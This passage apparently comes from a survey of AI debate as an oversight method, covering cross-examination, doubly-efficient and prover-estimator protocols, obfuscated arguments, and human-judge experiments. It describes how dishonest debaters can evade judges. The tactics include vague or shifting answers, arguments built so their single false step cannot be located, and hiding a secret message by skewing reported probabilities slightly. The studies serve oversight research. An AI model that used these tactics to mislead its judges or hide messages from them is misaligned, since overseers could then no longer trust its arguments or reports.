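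They were not certain that this works. A debater might keep her answers too vague to damage her argument or contradict what she says later. They thought a strategy that defeats cross-examination would probably combine evasion with inconsistency. Alice could also rely on $C$ without stating it. If she says only that "the second part of the range contributes 2", the refusal counts against her only if the judge works out that this requires 5 to be in the second part.

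An honest debater sometimes has to refuse to answer as well. If a copy of Bob is asked whether "the displacement due to the iceberg" increases, it can't truthfully say yes or no until someone defines the phrase. Under the strict version that Shah and colleagues describe, it would have to pick an answer anyway, which Alice could then quote out of context. A fairer rule would let the copy reject the question but require it to supply a statement it will stand by, such as "the ice's share rises and the total doesn't". An honest debater can usually do this, but a debater who relies on the ambiguity would have to give it up.

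### Contradictions that prove nothing

Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for copying in their experiments. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can send the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent settles on an answer there, and they replay the debate from that point. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

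The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their teammates wait outside. If Bob thinks Alice has changed her meaning, her teammate answers the same question without having seen the later debate. Bob's teammate reads both answers and tries to guess which came from Alice's teammate. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version, and readers of their write-up soon found problems with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always call for this test.

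One reader proposed asking a yes-no question instead and letting the challenger win if the two teammates' answers differ. The teammates could defeat this by always saying yes, though another reader suggested preventing that by randomly reversing the question for one of them. The first reader saw a more serious weakness, which was that the challenger could ask something so obscure and so far removed from the debate that two honest teammates would probably disagree about it.

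AI copies have the same weakness. If Alice finds a question on which Bob's copies split evenly, five answers will contradict each other 94% of the time, even if Bob is honest. Copies may also word the same answer differently, with one saying "dog" and another "canine". The judge therefore has to decide whether two answers really conflict and whether the conflict affects the disputed claim. In the "between" example this is easy, because Alice's whole argument depends on the intervals. On an obscure physics question, the judge may see only that one debater's answers contradict each other.

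Another reader pointed out that an absent teammate could match the changed answer by predicting the rest of the debate. A copy of an AI debater could do this too. It hasn't seen Bob attack the second count, but if it expects him to, it can give the changed answer. Bob might respond by becoming less predictable.

Alice wants her copies to agree with one another, so that Bob can't show a contradiction, but she doesn't want him to be able to predict what they will agree on. Barnes and colleagues thought that this game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. They worried that training might therefore keep cycling through strategies without settling on honest ones.

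### What copies add in theory

Without copies, even ideal debaters can settle only the problems in PSPACE, which can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. This is because a computer can determine who wins by searching the possible transcripts one at a time, which takes little more memory than storing one transcript. Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. For a problem in NEXP, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long.

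Suppose a short program describes a map with $2^{100}$ regions by computing which ones touch. Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two touching regions match. The colouring is too long for anyone to write out. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask about any two touching regions, and Alice would name two different colours. With cross-examination, he asks one copy of Alice about one region and another copy about its neighbour. Neither copy knows the other's question, so they can't adjust their answers to fit each other.

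If the copies answer from a fixed colouring and no valid colouring exists, two touching regions must have the same colour, and Bob can show them to the judge. If the copies make up colours as they go, he can ask several of them about one region and show that they disagree. Either way, the judge reads a few colours and runs the program once.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the copies can't communicate, and that the judge is a reliable algorithm. Bob also has to know which of the $2^{100}$ regions to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assume he does, because the debaters are copies of each other and each knows how the other would answer. One reader objected that a debater might sensibly spend all its effort on its own case and never learn what its opponent knows.

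### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power with a more realistic requirement, which they call doubly-efficient debate. They treat the task as a computation of $T$ steps, some of which require human judgement. The honest debater must be able to win with not much more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge should need only a few human judgements, no matter how long the task is.

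Without cross-examination, their protocol repeatedly halves the computation, as in the 2018 prime-counting game, and the judge has to check a full description of the computation's state at each halving. With cross-examination, Alice commits to every step in writing before she learns which one Bob will attack. Bob then names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier entries it depends on.

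People's judgements don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version with probabilities. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

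When nobody objects, a random draw based on Alice's estimate decides whether the debate treats the study as flawed. Neither debater can be trusted to make the draw, so each asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part of the sum. If one of the numbers is truly random, the result is too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this version Alice wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, and at most 40% when it is false and the other side plays honestly. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. The number of human judgements depends on a constant $K$ rather than on the length of the task. $K$ limits how far the final answer can move when the individual judgements change slightly. Even if $K$ is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed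 step, and Alice loses if her estimate is off by as little as one part in 600. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, but nobody could run the protocol with those constants.

The guarantee also covers only arguments that people could check themselves by carefully reading every step. It assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are reliably wrong about some questions.

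Writing everything out doesn't fully solve the problem of shifting meanings in English. Alice can't later reinterpret an entry in a formal computation, because it is either 0 or 1, but the word "between" stays ambiguous however many steps she writes down. If the judge would otherwise see only the step Bob named, the judge must also be shown the passage that fixes the word's meaning. Without that passage, Bob still needs a copy's answer to supply the meaning.

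### Consistent answers can still be slanted

Even a debater who never contradicts herself can choose what to emphasise. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe is right and wins, but she picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the judge never asked about the cause.

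Holland and colleagues study this in the probabilistic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Alice has a hidden message, either "yes" or "no". She shifts every probability she reports by a small amount $\Delta$, upward for "yes" and downward for "no". Bob can't successfully object to any single report, because each is accurate enough to pass the judge's test. Over many steps, though, the outcomes the judge sees tilt slightly in one direction.

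If $K$ is 1, Alice can shift each report by up to about 0.04 percentage points, so that 75% becomes 75.04%. Holland and colleagues prove that her chance of winning then stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself returns "yes". The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to

$$\Delta^2 T$$

until it levels off. With a shift that small, $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million steps, so this particular method matters only in extremely long debates. The bridge example needs no such length, because a person choosing among true statements in English has far more freedom than someone adjusting the fourth decimal place. The theorems don't measure that freedom.

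As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a persistent drift. The judge averages the errors in Alice's reports over the last $W$ steps, so random errors mostly cancel but a steady shift remains. A window of 256 steps is long enough to catch the largest shift in the example above. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her reports that much wins less than 1%. The drawback is that the judge has to gather human judgements for every step in the window. Alice might also get around the check by alternating upward and downward shifts in a pattern that a reader could decode, since the shifts would average to zero.

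### Accepting only what passes a check

All these protocols still let a debater's words influence the verdict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* removes that influence in a setting with one language model and one human reviewer. The reviewer accepts the model's claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out. The reviewer can ask for clarification, which uses up a round. The model's answer may suggest what to check next, but it doesn't count toward acceptance, so an evasive answer can't get the claim accepted.

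The main example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, so the model can't later change what counts as a conflict. The organiser then repeatedly draws one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding a problem. The draws are random because the model's answers could otherwise steer the organiser away from a broken requirement. The organiser may also follow up on suspicious entries, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random.

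Each passed check multiplies a running score by a factor slightly above 1, and the organiser accepts when the score is high enough. Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a faulty schedule. This takes 332 passed checks, enough to go through the whole list three times. A correct schedule would also have to pass all 332 despite the organiser's mistakes, so the method gives almost no guarantee that the organiser will accept it.

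An opponent could make nearly all of this work unnecessary. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, a debater who has noticed the clash can point to it, and a single comparison confirms it. But this works only if the opponent knows where the clash is, while random checks give the same protection even when nobody knows.

Random checks work better when each one has a good chance of catching an error. A quick random test of a matrix product catches a wrong result at least half the time. Using assumed rates of human error, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates that five such tests would miss a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who redoes the whole multiplication.

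The same paper includes simulations without prescribed checks. In these, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it and decided for itself when to accept. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was instructed to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model. This difference could be due to chance. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong ones without any change and only 25% of the right ones.

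Fixing the list of requirements in advance doesn't remove ambiguity, because someone still has to write the list. If one session ends at 10:30 and the next begins then, they overlap only if sessions include their end points. The conference example settles this by allowing back-to-back sessions. But if the organiser and the speakers understand "no conflicts" differently, the schedule can pass every check and still leave Lee with no time to change rooms.

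## Arguments whose flaw the honest debater cannot locate

Narrowing and cross-examination both work best when Bob knows where Alice's mistake is, but he may know only that there is one. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

Bob can be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing where. For example, if 341 were prime, $3^{340}$ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, but it leaves 56. (The test that 341 passed earlier used powers of 2.) Bob can therefore establish that 341 is not prime without learning that it is 11 times 31.

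A computer can quickly test whether a number $N$ with hundreds of digits is prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Suppose $N$ is the product of two huge primes and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt N$ into 100 ranges, sized so that a factor is about equally likely to be in each, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these 100 claims are true. Bob knows that one is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which.

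If Bob has to pick one of 100 ranges at random, he picks the one containing the false claim 1% of the time. If Alice then splits that range into 100 smaller ones, his chance of choosing correctly both times is one in 10,000. Halving has the same problem, because a debater who has to guess which half contains the error reaches a single faulty step among 1,024 only once in 1,024 debates.

### What the judge sees

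When Bob challenges a range, Alice can keep dividing it until the judge can test the remaining numbers directly. The judge will almost always find no factor, so Alice has answered the challenge truthfully. She can then ask Bob which range does contain a factor, and he can only say that one of them must. He sounds like a debater who makes vague accusations and won't commit, so a judge who takes responsiveness as a sign of truth will side with Alice.

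Bob can offer his own proof that $N$ is not prime, but Alice can respond as he does to hers, by saying that some step must be wrong though she can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this standoff with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. Whichever argument the two sides debate, they end at a single step that one calls correct and the other calls probably correct. That step is always correct in an honest argument and nearly always correct in an obfuscated one.

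Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that an argument of 100 steps is sound or has exactly one false step. Random checks change this very slowly:

| Different steps checked, all correct | Chance that the argument has a false step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 10 | 47.4% |
| 50 | 33.3% |
| 90 | 9.1% |

A judge who can check 90 steps hardly needs a debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments for the judge to check.

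The 2019 rules made this worse because, as Barnes and colleagues explain, they counted an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw. But Bob's failure to rebut Alice is evidence for her claim only to the extent that he would have found a flaw if there were one. He almost certainly wouldn't have found a factor of $N$, even if one existed. Alice probably would have found a mistake in the proof behind a standard primality test, because mathematicians understand such proofs well.

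Bob may be able to explain that difference to the judge, so Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. They worry about subjects where the honest debater knows from experience that a flaw would be hard to find but can't show the judge why.

### How to build one

Their method for building an obfuscated argument starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those claims in the same way.

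The problem has an exact version in formal logic. Let $F$ be the false claim that Alice has to defend, and let $A$ be any claim with a 50% chance of being true. She asserts $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since $F$ is false, the if-then statement is false if $A$ is true, and true if $A$ is false. So exactly one of Alice's two assertions is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether $A$ is true.

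She can split both assertions again with two more coin-flip claims, $B$ and $C$. This leaves four statements, of which exactly one is false:

| Facts that Bob doesn't know | The false statement |
|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

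After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 statements and still only one false one.

Barnes and Christiano said that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, including the iceberg problem. They saw no easy way to find the flaws short of reading every step. When a reader asked whether they had tried the arguments on other experts, Barnes said they hadn't done so systematically. It is therefore uncertain how well the arguments would hold up against a new expert.

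Banning long arguments that depend on every step wouldn't help, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim. An expert may reach the answer quickly using concepts learned from long experience, but an argument that a layperson can follow may be much longer, and the expert's concepts may not help to find errors in it.

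### Attempts to let Bob express his doubt

Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities, which required a change to the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the win goes to the debater whose figure is closer to the outcome, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating.

They therefore used a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score for stating the true probability. With a logarithmic rule, Bob falls behind by 0.02 points whenever the claim is true and gains 5.3 whenever it is false. Over 100 such claims, he can expect to lose about 2 points and gain about 10.6.

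They also let one probability depend on another. Bob can say that $A$ is 50% likely, and that "if $A$, then $F$" has no chance of being true if $A$ is true. This states his position exactly, but if the debate then narrows to one step out of 100, the judge still has to decide between Alice's 100% and Bob's 99%.

One reader suggested a second debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected Bob's reasons to be hard to defend, since he may only have a feeling that Alice's approach makes the problem messy. Another reader proposed that both sides write out their full arguments in advance, so that Bob can quote any unsupported passage. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, and doubly-efficient debate has the same limit.

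Such arguments greatly reduce the theoretical power of debate. Cross-examination had extended debate to NEXP, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano think that with realistic debaters, one can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a fast randomised algorithm can check.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different game, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is. Alice then has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

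1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol draws a set of true and false values from these probabilities and works out whether the claim would be true.
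4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he gives the last subclaim a probability of 60% and she says this is too low. She gains 0.4 if the judge rules the subclaim true and loses 0.6 if the judge rules it false. Alice also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

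In the debate about $N$, Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each of Alice's 100 claims therefore gets 99%, while her conclusion that $N$ is prime gets 0%. These figures are consistent, so she gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a range and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the range has no factor and loses 0.99 when it has one. On average she gets

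$$0.99\times0.01-0.01\times0.99=0.$$

Saying "too high" also gets her 0 on average. Bob doesn't need to name the flaw, because Alice can't show that his uncertainty is misplaced.

But if Alice secretly knew which range held the factor, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.99, even though her original answer was false. A reader raised this possibility in reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Irving answered that the protocol, like the 2018 game, needs evenly matched debaters, so that Bob knows what Alice knows.

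### Why a true argument may still lose

Suppose Alice has an honest argument of 100 steps, all true. Bob can still say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Whichever step Alice picks, she gains only 0.01.

The rewards are meant to penalize Bob heavily for such lies. The judge's ruling counts in full, and each earlier stage counts for $1/\rho$ as much as the next, where $\rho$ (rho) is a number the designer chooses. If $\rho$ is 4 and Alice breaks down her claim only once, the opening reward is 1/16. Bob then loses 0.0625 by agreeing with her but only 0.01 by lying, so he still lies.

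Bob has to make larger errors to do this if Alice has more evidence than her claim needs. Suppose she claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and 66 of them do. To deny this, Bob has to say that at least 17 of the 66 don't, so his probability for at least one paper must be off by about 26 percentage points or more.

| Alice's true argument | Bob's loss if he agrees | Bob's loss from the cheapest outright denial |
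|---|---|---|
| 100 steps that must all be true | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 0.0625 | 0.26 |

The protocol guarantees an honest Alice her reward only if her argument is *stable*. Suppose that each subclaim's value may be wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

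however the errors depend on one another. The argument from papers satisfies this with $\rho=4$, but the 100-step argument needs $\rho=100$.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains two main guarantees. If Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can secure an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times she breaks down a claim. If she answers falsely, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to zero, even if her argument is unstable and neither side can solve its subclaims. So an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true claim, but it doesn't help Alice get a false one accepted. The second guarantee holds on average over many questions and may fail on any one of them.

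Bob's strategy needs only a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's, but that limit grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a breakdown. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof also doesn't give Bob a usable way to find his probabilities, because it builds them by repeatedly correcting any difference from the truth that Alice could detect, and each correction requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy exists, but training might not find it.

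The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 revision.

### Objecting to how fragile an argument is

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

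This gives Bob a specific objection to an obfuscated argument. He can't say which of Alice's 100 steps is false, but he can show that one false step would overturn her conclusion, and the judge can verify this without knowing whether any step is true. Alice then has to give a sturdier argument. If she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob can object that a single bad paper would remove her majority. If she claims 66 but doesn't have a majority, at least 17 of those papers don't support her, so checking one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't.

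If the limit on $\rho$ is 4, Bob's chance of following an error through $d$ levels is at least $1/4^d$. At five levels this is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions would catch a false answer 95% of the time. Checking everything in a five-level tree with 99 subclaims at each split would take about 9.5 billion checks. This guarantee, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, holds for every question, and honest play is best whatever the other side does.

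The guarantee assumes the judge always answers correctly. If the judge made random mistakes on 1% of the final subclaims, an honest Alice would lose about 1% of debates and a dishonest one might lose only 1.1%. Telling them apart would then take far more than 3,000 repetitions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that any protocol that uses the judge only to answer individual questions needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to $\rho^d$. Better rules for such protocols therefore can't avoid this growth when an argument is long and every step matters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

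Barnes thought that prover-estimator debate shouldn't much change anyone's view of the original problem. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was always safe, but that it was difficult to accept the honest ones among them. She hoped for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would know where an argument's flaw was if it had one. Irving agreed. Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found sturdier arguments by using more independent lines of evidence.

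No one yet knows how often real questions have stable arguments, and both protocols are supported by proofs, not by trials with language models. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and lists weaker debaters and tests with language models as open problems.

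## Whether replies help human judges

Experiments with human judges mostly use free-text debates instead of these protocols. Researchers could test whether replies help by giving two groups of judges the same argument and objection, then showing the reply to only one group. They have tested model judges without the rebuttal turn, but the main studies of human judges compare whole formats that differ in several ways.

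### Objections that nobody answers

Two early studies from 2022 tested debates without replies. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used questions from the QuALITY dataset about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, experienced writers argued for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, quoting up to three snippets of the story in support. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers.

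On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, workers chose correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Adding the snippets raised this to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well gave 71.7%. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

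The writers had worked independently, so neither argument addressed the other. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need counter-arguments that point out specific faults. So for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to produce a counter-argument to each existing argument. Sixteen judges, picked for their accuracy in a pilot, could look at the story and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain. For comparison, they answered other questions with the snippets from both rounds but without the arguments.

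| What judges saw, and when it paid to answer | Correct at first | Correct after the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets only, if at least 60% sure | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Snippets and arguments, if at least 60% sure | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Snippets only, if at least 75% sure | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Snippets and arguments, if at least 75% sure | 60.6% | 64.7% |

Abstentions lower these percentages. In the last row, accuracy rose by 4.1 points after the counter-arguments, but by 3.4 points when judges saw only the new snippets, so the prose of the counter-arguments changed accuracy by less than a point. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant when abstentions were excluded.

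This design comes close to isolating the effect of an objection. In a sample that Parrish and colleagues checked, 85–90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they attacked. But nobody answered the counter-arguments, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a reply.

One question shows how another turn could have helped the judge. It was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one has bounty hunters in place of the masters. The critic of the wrong answer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The critic of the right answer objected that it hid the masters' bad intentions, and added that context clues suggested the masters were bounty hunters. Both objections went unanswered. With another turn, the defender of the right answer could have asked which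 clues these were, and the judge could have seen whether there were any.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY stories, but hid them from the judge. The debaters revealed short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The 19 people who debated and judged included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

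Verified quotations make some evasions easier to detect. If one debater says that the story mentions bounty hunters and the other asks where, the judge can see whether the first produces a passage, even without knowing the story. But a debater can still quote a genuine passage that doesn't answer the question, or leave out the sentence that follows it. And if the story has no bounty hunters, no single passage can show that, so the judge has to infer it from the first debater's failure to quote one that mentions them.

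Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Judges could question the speakers in both formats, and consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed more evidence because a judge had little reason to trust their claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if a well-informed opponent can't refute it.

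They then read the debates and consultancies that judges had got wrong and labelled what had happened. One case could have several labels.

| What happened | Share of wrongly judged consultancies | Share of wrongly judged debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest speaker failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest speaker | 20% | 38% |
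| Judge stopped too early, after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest speaker didn't respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |

The first row suggests a simple explanation for debate's advantage. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that settles the question, and the judge may never think to ask for it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. Two debaters with opposite aims would help the judge by revealing more of the story than one consultant, even if they never replied to each other.

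The last two rows are more relevant to replies, which judges who stopped after the openings never saw. These percentages represent very few cases, since judges got only about 24 debates wrong and 21% of that is about five. We also don't know how often judges stopped early or honest debaters failed to respond in the debates that judges got right. If both happened just as often in those debates, neither explains the errors.

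The scoring may have encouraged early stopping. Judges scored higher when they gave the right answer a higher probability, but each extra round lowered their score about as much as giving that answer 80% instead of 83%. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the openings, or after changing their minds.

They also had GPT-4 debate before human judges, who were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the debaters engaged with each other's arguments, judges gave GPT-4 1.6 and humans 2.5. So debate had no advantage when the debaters largely ignored each other. But GPT-4 also quoted only about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Either its poor evidence or its poor replies could explain the result.

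None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a reply. Moving from consultancy to debate adds objections, replies, an opposing case and another source of quotations all at once. We also cannot compare the 84% with the accuracies in the two earlier studies, because the judges in those studies could search the story themselves.

The prospect of a reply might also help, even if no one makes one. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters always faced the possibility of another round, so they had a reason to avoid claims that an opponent could expose. The writers in the two early studies had no such reason. If this matters, an experiment that hides replies from the judge would underestimate their value, because the debaters would already have written more careful openings. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives some evidence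 against a large effect, since it reports equal accuracy for debates of one and two turns, though with model judges.

### Whether judges' questions help

Judges who can speak during a debate could ask debaters to answer an objection they have ignored. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is the only human study here that tests such questions separately. It again used hidden QuALITY stories. The debater, GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 candidates for each speech, and another model picked the most persuasive. A tool checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

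In each of the three rounds, the debaters wrote simultaneously, having seen only the earlier rounds, so an objection made in the third could not get a reply. Each debater had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300, which kept the total length the same. The 21 human judges in the main test were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

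Judges were exactly as accurate when they read a finished transcript of the debate as when they could comment after each round, ask either debater a question or point to something that needed attention.

This isolates the effect of the judge's questions, but not of the debaters' replies to each other. The result is surprising because questions should let judges direct the debate towards what they are unsure about. The opponent may have already raised the most useful points, or judges may have asked about the wrong things. A judge who misses a dodge, as many of Rogers and Norton's viewers did, has no reason to ask about it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figures alone.

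The errors resembled those that Michael and colleagues found. In consultancies, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates, they usually went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, often by choosing poor quotations. Better evidence would therefore have helped in many of these debates, whether or not the replies were responsive.

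*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also warns that the results hold only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, a debater could invent another version of the story. The opponent could object that none of it happened, but the judge would have no way to check which debater was right.

### Debates about facts without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments without hidden text or verified quotations. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who wrote simultaneously, as in the previous study. Each had three turns of up to 100 words.

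Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that it had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. They chose again after the debate. Each person judged only one debate, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones.

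| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before, out of 100 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after, out of 100 | 67.9 | 73.4 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. After consultancy, nearly equal numbers of people switched to the right answer and to the wrong one, so accuracy hardly changed. Their confidence still rose more than it did after debate, apparently because they heard a persuasive speaker with no opponent.

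The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate helped judges. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, and with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The groups' changes in accuracy differ more clearly, at +16 points for debate and −3 for consultancy, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve.

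Debate raised accuracy most among people who started with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, which was still below half. Accuracy among people who started with the right belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant by itself after correction for the number of tests.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question. In a separate group of 89 people, 50.6% judged a statement correctly before seeing it debated, and 58.4% afterwards judged a different statement on the same general topic correctly. They interpret this as a sign that the benefit transferred. But the second figure wasn't significantly above chance, and the two figures are for different questions.

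The opening round of the debate about supersonic flight shows what replies could contribute. The honest debater said that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, and that a 1973 ban had restricted "a functioning market". The dishonest debater argued that the United States could hardly ban something that didn't exist. Neither had seen the other's opening. In the next round, the honest debater could ask how Concorde had carried passengers if no such aircraft existed. The dishonest debater could ask how a 1973 ban had restricted a service that began in 1976, and the honest debater could answer that the ban kept Concorde off routes across the United States once it was flying.

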